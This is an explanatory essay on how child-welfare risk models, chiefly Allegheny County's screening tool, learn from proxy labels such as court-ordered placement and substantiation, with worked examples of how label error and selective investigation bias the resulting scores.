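# When training labels record institutional decisions instead of harm

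## How child-welfare decisions become training labels

Supervised learning is a kind of machine learning in which a model learns from past cases. Each case pairs a set of facts, the predictors, with one recorded answer, the label. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model then estimates the answer for new cases, where it isn't yet known. An estimate of the chance of a bad event is usually called a risk score.

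No database lists the children in a city who are suffering abuse or neglect, but a child-protection agency has a long record of which families it investigated, what its investigators concluded, and which children a court took from their homes. A developer who wants to predict abuse or neglect (the target harm) therefore uses one of these recorded outcomes as a substitute, called a proxy label. The model then learns to predict what the agency does. This is nearly the same as predicting harm if the agency's decisions follow harm closely, but if they also depend on other things, such as which families the neighbours report or what the rules were that year, the model learns those influences too.

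The best-documented example is child protection in the United States, and much of the documentation comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million people. The county's Department of Human Services has used a predictive model to help screen reports of maltreatment since August 2016. The department has published how its contractors built the model, what they later changed and why.

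### From a phone call to a court order

*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) cites an estimate that roughly one in three American children comes into contact with the child-protection system by age 18. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the Allegheny model under contract to the county. Procedures differ between states, so the following example shows how Pennsylvania would handle a hypothetical report.

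A teacher in Pittsburgh phones the child-abuse hotline about an eight-year-old boy who keeps arriving at school hungry and unwashed. He has told her that he looks after his five-year-old sister most evenings. State staff sort the report into one of two legal categories. Child Protective Services (CPS) reports allege abuse or severe neglect, and the county must start investigating them within 24 hours. General Protective Services (GPS) reports mostly allege other neglect, truancy or drug use by a parent, and the county can choose whether to investigate them. The teacher's report is a GPS report, as were about five in six of the county's reports in 2015.

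A call screener at the county's intake office now checks the names against the county's data warehouse, which links child-welfare files to records from the jail, the juvenile probation office and mental-health services. The screener adds anyone else in the household and decides, with a supervisor, whether to screen the report in for investigation or screen it out. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) reports that the county screened out 52% of about 116,000 GPS referrals between April 2010 and May 2016. Until the summer of 2016, the county had to send a worker to visit before it could screen out a GPS report involving a child of six or younger, so the five-year-old sister would have prompted a visit. The county then lowered the age to three, so the same call a few months later might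 have been screened out without one.

The database keeps the date, the allegation, the people named and the decision from this step, along with a reason if the report goes no further. It also marks some children as "victim" and others as "other child". Frontline staff told the model's developers that this marking was somewhat arbitrary, and the developers chose to ignore it and score every child on the report.

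Suppose the screener and supervisor screen the report in. An investigator in a regional office visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, may collect medical information, and has 60 days to finish. For a CPS report, the investigation leads to a determination of whether abuse occurred, and the person responsible may be placed on a state registry, as the county explains in its summary of the *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). A finding that the evidence supports the allegation is called substantiation. A GPS investigation cannot put anyone on the registry, and the model's developers found that substantiated maltreatment had no very clear meaning for GPS referrals. Substantiation, the most obvious candidate for a training label, is therefore not a useful one for the boy and his sister or for most children reported in Allegheny County.

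The investigator and a supervisor also decide whether to open a case, which can bring monitoring by a social worker or services such as treatment for a parent. The database stores this as a yes or a no. A yes usually means that they judged the family to need help, but until 15 March 2019 any investigation that reached its sixtieth day also became an open case automatically. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, record that a change in state policy then reversed the rule, so that investigations reaching day 60 were automatically closed without a case, and that the acceptance rate fell noticeably. An investigation of the boy's family that reached day 60 would therefore have been recorded as a yes in February 2019 but a no in April, even if conditions at home were the same.

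Placement, the removal of a child from home into foster care or another out-of-home setting, requires a court order. A judge can order it during an investigation or at any time after a case opens, when there are imminent and unresolved concerns for the child's safety. Among children on GPS reports from 2010 to 2014, 13% of those the county screened in were placed within two years, compared with 5% of those it screened out. The file records the removal, each placement and the exit from care. States must also send these records to a federal database, the Adoption and Foster Care Analysis and Reporting System, described in Child Trends' (2026) guide to child-welfare data.

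Suppose instead that the county screens out the teacher's report, and in the spring a neighbour calls about the same children. The neighbour's call creates a re-referral, which is a new report that no official has judged yet. In the same 2010 to 2014 data, 53% of the screened-out children and 45% of the screened-in children were re-referred within two years.

Agencies set up these files for purposes other than measuring harm. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms*, trace the state systems to a 1995 federal programme that paid for electronic case management and required states to report to national databases. Risk tools came later and used the data these systems already held. Deletion rules also affect what a model can learn. According to Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, Pennsylvania's expungement policy before 2015 removed most CPS records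 from the county's files too. The county's model was trained on referrals from 2010 to 2014, which suggests that its training data included relatively few reports alleging outright abuse.

### Two labels, then one

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool grew out of a public tender in 2014. The winning team, led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, wrote that the ideal data would show which reported children came to harm over the next two years if nobody intervened. Nobody has such data, and it would be wrong to collect it. In the real files, half the children had been investigated, and the investigation itself affected what happened to them next.

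The team ruled out substantiation for the reason above. Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment were objective, but there were too few. Between 2010 and early 2015, they involved 21 children who had been the subject of an earlier call, and the county had screened out 10 of those calls. That left re-referral and placement. The team argued that nobody should need to call again after a good decision to screen out, so one model would predict re-referral among screened-out children. A good decision to screen in should identify children in serious danger, so a second model would predict placement among screened-in children.

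The developers recognized a weakness in the argument for using placement as a label. If an investigation brings help and the help works, screening a child in should make placement less likely, and a high placement rate among investigated children would be a sign of failure. Placement indicates a well-chosen investigation only if a good share of removals would have happened anyway. The team assumed this without testing it, and it is hard to see how they could have tested it with the files.

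Version 1 of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool went live in August 2016. Its developers had about 77,000 records, each covering one child on one referral, and kept 112 of more than 800 candidate predictors. The tool ranked each child from 1 to 20 on two models, one predicting placement and the other re-referral, and the call screener saw only the family's highest score on either model. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, give an example in which an older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, a younger one scores 7 and 11, and the screener sees 15. Here the 15 is a forecast of future phone calls, but if the older child's two scores were swapped, it would be a forecast of a court's placement decision.

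At the end of November 2018, the county switched to Version 2, which dropped the re-referral model and kept only the model predicting placement within two years. Vaithianathan and colleagues give four reasons for the change. Children could have high re-referral scores because of custody disputes or other situations in which people call repeatedly about one issue. Incoming calls are also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model that predicts future calls tends to over-represent Black children. Screeners found that reports with high re-referral scores often did not seem to warrant investigation. Finally, when the developers compared both sets of scores with hospital injury records, the re-referral scores added no information beyond the placement scores.

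These are good reasons, and the first two indicate that the label recorded the behaviour of callers. They do not show that placement measures harm. Caseworkers and judges decide on placement, which still depends on callers because a family nobody reports will seldom reach a court. The developers write that, with true maltreatment rates so hard to establish, "we are left predicting measures of child maltreatment defined by the child protection system". They call it a valid concern that such a model may predict the system's response instead of the underlying risk. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a study of how to spot harmful AI projects early, also describes entry into foster care as the tool's proxy for long-term maltreatment.

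For Version 2, the team started with records of 82,211 child-referrals and trained only on the 45,801 that the county had investigated. It used LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors by setting their weights to zero, which left 126 of the 451 predictors. Scores still run from 1 to 20, with 5% of child-referrals at each score, so a 20 means the top 5% for predicted likelihood of placement.

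To say how well the scores work, the developers report the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Say that a court removed two children, with scores of 18 and 9, and left three at home, with scores of 12, 6 and 3. That makes six possible pairs of a removed child and a child who stayed. The 18 beats all three of the others and the 9 beats two, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 83%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. Version 2 reached 76% overall, 74% for Black children and 77% for everyone else. (The published figures for Version 1 were slightly higher, from 77% to 78%, but the developers later found them inflated, because brothers and sisters had ended up on both sides of the split between training and test data.)

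In all of these figures, a positive case is a child whom a court removed. A child who suffered at home but was not removed counts as a negative, so giving that child a high score would lower a model's AUC.

Version 2 also added firmer rules for using the score. If the family's score is 18 or more and there is a child aged 16 or younger, the screener sees "High-Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and the software defaults to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it with a written reason. The developers expected this to apply to 24% of referrals. A low-risk protocol recommends screening out the referral. It covered about 4% of referrals until October 2019, when the county widened it to scores of 12 or less where every child is at least seven. Supervisors often override both defaults.

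The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) states in a review of research on such tools that investigators and caseworkers never see the score. Seeing it could affect the label, because an investigator who knew that a family had scored 19 might be quicker to seek a removal, which would help make the tool's forecast come true. The separation may be incomplete. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince note that the field-screening staff, who visit some families before the decision to investigate, gained access to the scores in 2018.

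### The tool and its relatives in 2026

The county re-estimated the model with new data elements and weights on 23 July 2019. Its 2024 review uses the name "AFST V3" for scores from that month onward, so V3 is presumably this re-estimated model. The review also confirms that the versions after the first predict only removal. In autumn 2026, the county still described the tool as in use but didn't give a version number.

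Allegheny County describes its screening score less precisely to the public than in its methodology. On its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". On another page with the same title, it has described the score as the likelihood of "future involvement in child welfare". The training label is court-ordered removal. A parent or new screener who read only the first page would think the model had learned from records of harm.

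Another county's tool uses the same label. In the field experiment described in *Better Together?* (2025), the screen reminds workers what share of children at each score the authorities removed within two years. Sources differ on how many agencies use such tools. The ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021) found them in at least 11 states and reported that 26 states and the District of Columbia had considered them, though its survey also included tools that score places. Saxena and Guha's *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports that Illinois and Los Angeles County had shut programmes down and that Oregon followed in June 2022. Yet in December 2025, StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* named both Oregon and Los Angeles County among "only a handful" of adopters. Los Angeles County may have started again with a different tool,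 since Allegheny's 2024 review also lists it as a user, but the sources on Oregon conflict.

Use of predictive models is likely to grow. The federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) says in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) that most American agencies still rely on questionnaires that caseworkers fill in by hand, and it wants them to switch to predictive models. In 2026 it awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions, including Texas, Ohio and New Jersey, for three-year pilots due to begin on 30 September, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Some pilots will sort hotline calls. Others will deal with foster placements or paperwork, where the labels will be different.

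The developers of AI chat systems face a similar choice of label. They want answers that are true, useful and safe, but for most questions they have no record of which answers are. So they show a person or another model two responses to the same request and record which one the judge prefers, which is called a preference label. They use many thousands of these labels to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then use the scores to train the chat system. The judges follow a company's written instructions with limited time and knowledge of the subject, much as a screener follows a county's rules. The reward model therefore learns primarily what judges choose under those instructions. Their choices may not match what is true or safe, just as placement may not match harm, but this similarity alone doesn't show that the errors are of the same kind or size.

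## Tracing the decisions behind a label

Anyone who builds or audits a risk model should write down the target harm in one sentence before looking at which outcomes the files contain. For a hotline model, the sentence has to cover the kind of harm, who causes it, how serious it is, when it happens and what the agency does in the meantime. The agency's part is easy to forget. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of how language models formulate risk predictions, defines the target for hotline screening as the harm to expect if nobody intervenes. This is written E[Y(0) | X], where X is what the screener knows about the report, Y(0) is what would happen to the child without an intervention, and E is the average over all children with the same X.

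Federal law supplies some of the wording for the target. *The Standard of Proof in the Substantiation of Child Abuse and Neglect* (Kahn, Gupta-Kagan and Hansen, 2017) quotes a definition that covers anything a parent or caretaker does or fails to do that leads to a child's death, serious physical or emotional harm, or sexual abuse, or that creates an imminent risk of serious harm. For the boy and his sister in Pittsburgh, the target might be whether, if the county does not investigate, something a caregiver does or fails to do will cause either child serious physical or emotional harm within two years of the teacher's call.

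Another agency might reasonably set a lower threshold and include hunger or missed schooling. *Aligning a Household-Level Service Array Through a Jurisdiction-Wide Child Maltreatment Prevention Effort*, a protocol for a modelling study, notes that a century of research and government interest has produced no universally accepted definition of maltreatment. Under the protocol, the researchers and the local governing body will choose the outcome together. Whatever threshold they choose, they will have to use a proxy. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write Y* for the target that nobody observes and Y for the proxy label, and they call the systematic difference between the two "target variable bias". To find the source of this bias, an auditor has to trace how Y gets into the database.

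### Every decision before the record

The next step is to list each decision someone must make before the label exists. Substantiation requires a long series of decisions, from the first phone call to the investigator's finding.

Most reports of child maltreatment never lead an agency to count a child as a victim. Child Welfare Monitor's blog post *Child Maltreatment 2024: did abuse and neglect really decline?* (2026) reports that agencies nationwide received about 4.4 million referrals in fiscal year 2024, screened in 47.1% of them (down from 57.6% in 2017) and counted 532,228 children as victims. Some of the rules for screening out reports have little to do with how badly a child is suffering. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky* (2026) lists acceptance criteria that include the child's age, whether the accused person is a caretaker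 and whether staff can locate the child.

Many states also send some reports to an "alternative response", in which a worker assesses the family and offers services but does not decide whether maltreatment occurred. About 14% of the children who received any response in 2024 got an alternative response, nearly as many as the 15.8% whom agencies counted as victims. A developer who trains a model on substantiation has to decide whether to drop these children or treat them as negatives. Pennsylvania's GPS reports do not reach the federal database, so the teacher's call would not appear in the national figures. The state received 176,496 GPS reports in 2024, compared with 41,070 CPS reports.

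For reports that reach an investigator, the finding depends on the state's standard of proof. Kentucky's regulations, quoted in childlaw.us' *Child Abuse Investigations*, require an admission, a court finding or a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that maltreatment is more likely than not. New York used to require only "some credible evidence" but recently moved to a preponderance. Kahn and colleagues studied 7.9 million reports from 2000 to 2012, when five states raised their standard. A higher standard cut the odds of substantiation by 14% on average, and the effect was concentrated in allegations that are hard to prove. Their separate estimates for individual states were smaller, at 1% to 5%. They also found that each additional death of a child in foster care raised a state's odds of adopting a higher standard by 80%, so one death can affect how investigators label thousands of unrelated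 children in later years.

States also change their definitions of maltreatment. Texas now counts neglect only if a parent showed "blatant disregard" for the consequences and the child suffered harm or was in immediate danger. Texas and New York mention their new rules when explaining why they report fewer victims. Child Welfare Monitor doubts this explanation because the national share of children with an "unsubstantiated" result barely changed between 2018 and 2024, but a national average could easily hide a change in two states. The differences between states are much larger than any of these effects. New Jersey reported 1.2 victims per 1,000 children in 2024 and Maine reported 15.4, but it is hard to believe that children in Maine suffer more than ten times as much maltreatment.

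*The Organizational Context of Substantiation in Child Protective Services Cases* compares US counties and finds that caseload pressure, the standard of evidence and the availability of alternatives to investigation all predict substantiation rates. These factors had more influence on neglect and physical abuse allegations than on sexual abuse allegations, so a model that pools all types of maltreatment will learn from labels of uneven quality. Substantiation also varied by race in *Physical abuse of young children reported by medical professionals*, which covers 2014 to 2023. After adjustment for other recorded factors, Black children had 14% higher odds of substantiation than white children, and Asian children had 32% lower odds. The study can't show how much of these gaps reflects real differences in abuse.

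For a child to be placed in foster care, a caseworker has to ask for removal and a judge has to agree. Provencher, Gupta-Kagan and Hansen explain in *The standard of proof at adjudication of abuse or neglect* that each state sets its own standard of proof for the trial. Some require "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than a preponderance. The judge hears mostly about families whom a caseworker has already singled out. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, a critique of risk assessment, cites research in which the worker's opinion of risk sometimes explained most of the variation in removals. It adds that caseworkers average less than two years' experience. The supply of foster homes probably matters too, since a caseworker with nowhere to send a child has a reason to look for another solution.

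Re-referral has the shortest chain of decisions. Somebody has to call again, and staff have to connect the new report with the old one. Staff can miss that connection, and the Kentucky commission lists unlinked repeat reports among the common criticisms of the state's intake process. Reporting laws also directly affect this label. Pennsylvania widened the group of professionals who must report suspicions at the end of 2014, and referrals rose. Texas and Arkansas banned anonymous reports shortly before the 2024 fiscal year, and referrals fell by about 6% in Texas and about 10% in Arkansas. Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024) finds that laws obliging professionals to report do not necessarily make the reports more accurate.

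| | Substantiation | Placement | Re-referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier decisions** | Someone reports the child; a screener accepts the report; the agency chooses to investigate | Someone reports the child; the agency investigates or opens a case; a caseworker asks for removal | Someone makes a first report; someone later has a new concern |
| **Who decides** | An investigator | A judge, usually on a caseworker's evidence | The caller, though staff must link the reports |
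| **Standard of proof** | Often a preponderance of the evidence; sometimes less | Varies by state; "clear and convincing" evidence at trial in some | None; suspicion is enough |
| **What else moves the decision** | Legal definitions, caseload, alternative response, who reported the family | The caseworker's opinion of risk, court rules, probably the supply of foster homes, who reported the family | Reporting laws, bans on anonymous calls, how many professionals see the child |
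| **Harms that never reach the record** | Harm that nobody reports, that a screener turns away or that nobody can prove | Harm to children who stay at home, whether or not the agency knows about it | Harm that nobody notices, or that people have given up reporting |
| **Records that may involve no harm** | Findings based on risk alone; mistaken findings | Removals because of a danger that has not led to harm; unnecessary removals | Repeat calls in a custody dispute; mistaken or malicious calls |

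The last two rows matter most to a developer because they describe children whose labels will be wrong even if clerks record every decision correctly. The damage to a model depends on how common these errors are and which children they affect. Researchers have tried to determine both for substantiation.

### What a substantiated report means

*Unraveling "Unsubstantiated"* (Drake, 1996) objected to using substantiation as a proxy for whether a report was justified. Under Drake's harm/evidence model, a worker substantiates a report only when both the harm and the evidence pass a threshold. *Substantiation* (Drake, Fuller and colleagues, 2010), a set of conference slides, illustrates the model with two families. In one, a child has a bruise in the shape of his father's belt buckle and tells a credible story, and the father admits it. The other family has a history of neglect, and a second child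 dies with a diagnosis of possible sudden infant death syndrome. The death may be the far graver case, but an investigator would find the bruise much easier to substantiate.

Caseworkers' ratings mostly fit this account. *Caseworker Judgments and Substantiation* (Cross and Casanueva, 2009) used a national survey in which caseworkers rated the harm, risk and evidence in 4,515 children's cases. They had substantiated 29.9% of the cases, and their evidence ratings predicted substantiation better than their harm ratings did. Drake and colleagues report that the two-threshold rule correctly predicted the decision for 85 of every 100 children. In 9 of every 100 cases, the worker believed that the child had suffered moderate to severe harm but did not substantiate the report, and in 4 of those 9 the worker considered the evidence sufficient. Since about 70 of every 100 reports were unsubstantiated,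 roughly one in eight negative labels belonged to a child whose caseworker believed there had been moderate to severe harm.

In Ontario, whether a worker substantiates a report of maltreatment seems to depend more on the worker's view of future risk than on evidence of physical harm. Stoddart, Trocmé and Fluke (2018), in *Substantiated Child Maltreatment*, analysed forms that workers filled in after investigations at 17 agencies in 2013, covering 5,265 children. Evidence of physical harm multiplied the odds of substantiation by 2.8, while a worker's belief that there was a significant risk of future maltreatment multiplied them by 6.6. The odds were also about 1.5 times higher if a parent was uncooperative, 1.8 times higher if a professional had made the report, and 1.6 times higher if the family had two or more housing problems. They were lower for children with physical or cognitive difficulties,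 who may be less able to describe what happened. Workers recorded the finding and their view of future risk on the same form, so some may have decided that a family was risky because they had just substantiated the report. If instead their view of future risk influenced the finding, a model trained on this label is partly learning to imitate workers' forecasts.

Another way to judge the label is to see what happens to the children afterwards. *Defining maltreatment according to substantiation* (Hussey, Marshall and colleagues, 2005) pooled data on 806 children from four American sites and compared those with substantiated and unsubstantiated reports between the ages of four and eight. At age eight, the groups did not differ significantly on any of ten measures of behaviour and development, before or after adjustment for earlier functioning, earlier maltreatment and family background. The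 children were all high-risk, and the researchers recommended repeating the work with more representative samples and controlling for the effect of social services.

Kohl, Jonson-Reid and Drake (2009), in *Time to Leave Substantiation Behind*, used a national survey of about 6,000 children. They analysed the 1,820 who had no known earlier report, stayed at home after the investigation and had complete outcome data. Of the children with substantiated reports, 15.3% were later reported again, 8.1% had a substantiated re-report and 5.3% entered foster care. For children with unsubstantiated reports, the figures were 18.0%, 4.5% and 3.7%. In their slides, Drake and colleagues report that none of the three differences was statistically significant, but they add that the sample was probably too small to confirm the difference in substantiated re-reports. An earlier study of 60,000 children in Missouri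 also found no difference in new reports overall, but it found moderate differences in substantiated re-reports and foster care. All of these outcomes are also agency records, so both studies compare one proxy label with others.

A study from Illinois supports the opposite conclusion. Fuller and Nieto (2009), in *Substantiation and Maltreatment Rereporting*, started with every child reported in the state between 1999 and 2004 and kept the 188,471 with no earlier investigation. They matched substantiated cases with unsubstantiated ones that were similar in age, type of allegation, source of the report and other facts. Over the next 12 months, the substantiated group had a significantly higher risk of a new report.

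Services may explain part of the disagreement. According to Drake and colleagues, about 60% of substantiated families receive services, compared with 30% of the rest. If services work, they will improve the substantiated children's later outcomes and shrink the difference between the groups. Fuller and Nieto left out families for whom the agency had opened a case, which removes much of this effect but probably also many of the most serious cases. The make-up of the comparison group also matters. *The impact of contamination bias when replicating maltreatment effects on child behavior* uses a later round of the same national survey to identify children whose reports were unsubstantiated but whose caregivers described maltreatment. With enough such children in the comparison group, a study could find no difference even if maltreatment does lasting damage.

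Canadian agencies and surveys often separate "suspected" cases from "unfounded" ones, where the evidence indicates that no maltreatment occurred. *Differentiating between substantiated, suspected, and unsubstantiated maltreatment in Canada* (Trocmé, Knoke and colleagues, 2009) split cases into substantiated, suspected and unfounded, and the substantiated cases looked clearly different from the unfounded ones. This suggests that substantiation probably carries some information about harm. But most American data combine suspected and unfounded cases, so an American "unsubstantiated" label is weak evidence that a child is safe. A developer who has to use the label should at least keep the suspected cases separate if the files allow it.

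### Asking what a perfect model would leave unsolved

A thought experiment can show which of these worries a more accurate model would resolve. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018), whose authors include the developers of the Allegheny tool, proposes imagining an oracle that knows with perfect accuracy which children a court will place in foster care. Any worries that remain even with the oracle are about the label or what people do with it, rather than the model's statistical accuracy, so better software cannot remove them.

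When the team tested a copy of Allegheny's Version 1 placement model, courts had removed 50% of the Black children with a score of 20 but only 30% of the white children with the same score. The oracle would correct this disparity because it would be right about every removal in both groups. But if neighbours, screeners and caseworkers acted on milder concerns when a family was Black, removal would correspond to a different level of harm in each group, and the oracle would reproduce that difference exactly. The team's best new model raised the AUC from 74% to 80%, which brings it closer to the oracle but does not address this problem.

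If the oracle answers that no court will remove the boy in Pittsburgh, he may be safe, or he may go hungry for two years without anyone taking the case to a judge. In the county's 2010 to 2014 data, courts placed only 13% of screened-in children within two years, so the oracle would have answered "no" for the rest. Few people would call all of those investigations pointless. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly write that an investigation may be justified even if it counts as a false positive for placement.

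Even after a "yes" from the oracle, it would be hard for the screener to decide whether to investigate, because the answer does not show whether an investigation would prevent the removal, cause it or have no effect. It also does not include the reason for the removal, which the screener would need to decide what kind of help to send.

### The case for placement

The developers acknowledge most of these problems but still have a strong case. Nobody can observe true maltreatment rates, so a county that rejects every imperfect label has to rely on screeners alone. Screeners have minutes to search hundreds of records, may give too much weight to a recent tragedy, and seldom learn whether the children they screened out came to harm. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite decades of research in which statistical models generally predicted better than human experts.

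If the label has to come from the agency's files, placement has clear advantages over the alternatives. It is a definite event with a date, whereas substantiation had no clear meaning for most of Allegheny's reports and re-referral counted custody disputes. Placement usually requires a caseworker and a court to agree, and it is so drastic that they should seldom choose it over something trivial. *Better Together?* calls it one of an agency's "relatively firm indicators of severe concern". Call screeners also do not make placement decisions, which limits the risk that the scores will influence the label.

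*Better Together?* describes a randomized trial in which workers who could consult a placement score chose which families to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 21% lower than in the control group. The workers did not follow the scores mechanically, so the result supports giving them the score as one piece of information among several, but it doesn't show that the scores alone would have picked the right families.

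This argument is convincing as a reason to prefer placement to substantiation or re-referral, but less convincing as a reason to think placement measures harm. A removal is a fairly strong sign that something was badly wrong, but the absence of a removal is a weak sign that a child was safe, and the model is trained on both. Placement also protects only partly against feedback, because a screener cannot order a removal but can send the investigator whose visit leads to one.

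### Predicting the agency on purpose

A developer can also defend using placement as the label by saying openly that the model predicts the agency's decisions, not harm. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2020) uses more than 30,000 Allegheny hotline calls to predict whether the county would offer a family services if it screened the call in. The paper describes the offer of services as an institutional decision, which it is.

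Sometimes the user needs to predict the recorded decision itself. A manager who recruits foster parents wants to know how many children the courts will place next year, whether or not the courts are right. A programme that helps families stay together could reasonably look for parents who are likely to lose a child, because removal matters in itself and foster care can expose children to new dangers. In both cases, a model that predicts the decision well serves its purpose for as long as the agency's rules stay roughly the same.

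Hotline screening is harder to defend in this way. Predicting whether an investigation would lead to services could spare some families a pointless visit, but only if past investigators offered services to the families who needed them. Suppose a county had no places in addiction treatment for several years, so investigators offered nothing to parents with addictions. A model trained on those cases would predict that investigating these parents won't lead to services, and it would keep giving them low scores after new places opened. An honest description of the label would not prevent this mistake, but it would help a supervisor recognize it.

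The people who use the score and the families it affects also need to see this description. Allegheny's public page instead refers to a child "experiencing harm". A county that plainly says its score predicts removals must still explain why a likely removal is a good reason to investigate. If it answers that courts remove children who are in danger, it is making a claim about harm, and that claim needs its own evidence.

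## Calculating what label errors do to a model

Tracing a label shows what can go wrong with it. An auditor then has to work out how each problem affects a model, because correcting one can leave another untouched. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues sort the problems into five sources of bias: outcome measurement error, intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding. All five can affect a hotline model.

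### Five sources of bias

Outcome measurement error is the gap between the target harm and the proxy label. For example, the boy in Pittsburgh goes hungry, but no court removes him from his home. The gap could exist even if the county investigated every report. The other four problems arise only when someone's decision affects the outcome or whether anyone observes it.

Intervention effects are changes that the decision itself causes. Suppose an investigator finds that the boy's mother is drinking heavily and gets her into treatment, and the children stay safely at home. The file then shows an investigation and no placement. A model trained on many such files learns to rate families like this one as low-risk, although the children may have been in serious danger before the visit. A screener who relied on the model might screen out the next such family, and nobody would arrange treatment.

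Selective labels are outcomes that an agency observes only if it makes a particular decision. Courts seldom remove a child from a family the agency has not investigated, so the absence of a placement after a screened-out report is weak evidence that the child was safe. In Allegheny County, courts placed 5% of screened-out children, presumably after a later report. The other 95% have a negative label, which may only reflect the lack of an investigation.

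Selection bias occurs when the agency's past decisions depended on the family's characteristics, so the cases with outcomes differ from the rest. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of alleged abusers with a history of abuse, whose cases are more likely to be screened in. These families also have longer files. A model trained on them may do worse with a family the county has never dealt with.

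Confounding occurs when something outside the data affects both the decision and the outcome. The teacher might mention on the phone that the boy seems terrified of going home. That makes the screener more likely to send an investigator and may also make a removal more likely. Version 2 of the Allegheny tool, unlike Version 1, uses the category of the allegation, but its inputs don't include the teacher's words. Two calls can therefore give the model identical inputs even when one was much more alarming.

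Most research on how people work with predictive models does not account for these problems. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments and found that in 66 of them, the researchers treated the proxy as the target, gave the person and the model the same information, and assumed that decisions do not affect outcomes.

### From harm to the recorded label

To calculate the combined effect of several errors, take all the reports that share the same recorded facts, x. Four quantities determine how often these children get a positive label:

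- h(x) is the harm rate, the share of the children who suffer the target harm.
- s(x) is the share of the reports that the agency investigates.
- t(x) is the chance that an investigated child who suffered harm gets a positive label.
- f(x) is the chance that an investigated child who suffered no harm gets one anyway.

A child whom nobody investigates gets a negative label. An investigated child can get a positive label in two ways. With probability h(x), the child has suffered harm, and the agency records it with probability t(x). With probability 1 − h(x), the child has not, and the agency records harm by mistake with probability f(x). Adding the two and multiplying by the chance of an investigation gives:

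P(label | x) = s(x)[h(x)t(x) + (1 − h(x))f(x)]

The formula assumes that, among reports with the same x, investigation is unrelated to harm, so the harm rate among investigated children is h(x). Good screeners will violate this assumption, because their job is to pick out the worst cases and they hear details that the database lacks. Suppose that 1,000 reports with the same x include 100 harmed children, and the county investigates 300. If the choice were unrelated to harm, about 30 of the 300 investigated children would be harmed, or 10%. If screeners use details from the calls and pick out 60 harmed children, the harm rate among those investigated is 20%, double the true rate for these reports.

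The formula also treats investigations as recording harm but not preventing it. If they do prevent harm, the records of investigated families reflect the harm rate with an investigation, but the screener needs to know the rate without one.

If s, t and f are the same for every kind of report, the formula simplifies to s[f + h(x)(t − f)], which rises steadily with h(x) as long as harmed children are more likely than unharmed ones to get a positive label. With s at 50%, t at 80% and f at 5%, harm rates of 2%, 10% and 20% produce recorded rates of 3.25%, 6.25% and 10%. The recorded rates are in the right order, but they overstate harm rates below 4% and understate those above it. This fits a result cited in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), that training on error-prone labels causes systematic bias even when the individual errors have no pattern.

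Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) use an equation of the same form in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, and also note that fixed error rates do not change the order of cases. A county that only ranks its reports from 1 to 20 could therefore tolerate large errors of this kind, provided it had enough data to learn the ranking. Errors that vary with x are much harder to tolerate.

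### Two groups with the same amount of harm

An invented county has two groups of 1,000 reported children, and 100 children in each group suffer harm. The county investigates 60% of the reports about Group A and 30% of those about Group B, perhaps because Group A's families have longer files. In both groups, t is 80% and f is 5%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Children** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
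| **Harmed children** | 100 | 100 |
| **Investigated children** | 600 | 300 |
| **Harmed children investigated** | 60 | 30 |
| **Harmed children with a positive label** | 48 | 24 |
| **Unharmed children investigated** | 540 | 270 |
| **Unharmed children with a positive label** | 27 | 13.5 |
| **All positive labels** | 75 | 37.5 |
| **Recorded rate among all children** | 7.5% | 3.75% |
| **Recorded rate among investigated children** | 12.5% | 12.5% |

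(Fractional numbers of children are averages.) Group A's recorded rate is twice Group B's, although their harm rates are identical, so a model trained on all 2,000 labels would score Group A as twice as dangerous. If Group B's harm rate were instead anywhere between Group A's 10% and nearly 27%, its recorded rate would still be lower than Group A's, and the model would rank the more dangerous group as the safer one.

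A reversal of this kind has happened in American health care. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) describes research by Obermeyer and colleagues on programmes for patients with complex needs, where a model used healthcare costs as a proxy for need. Black patients often cost considerably less than equally ill white patients, so a model that predicted cost well could put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones.

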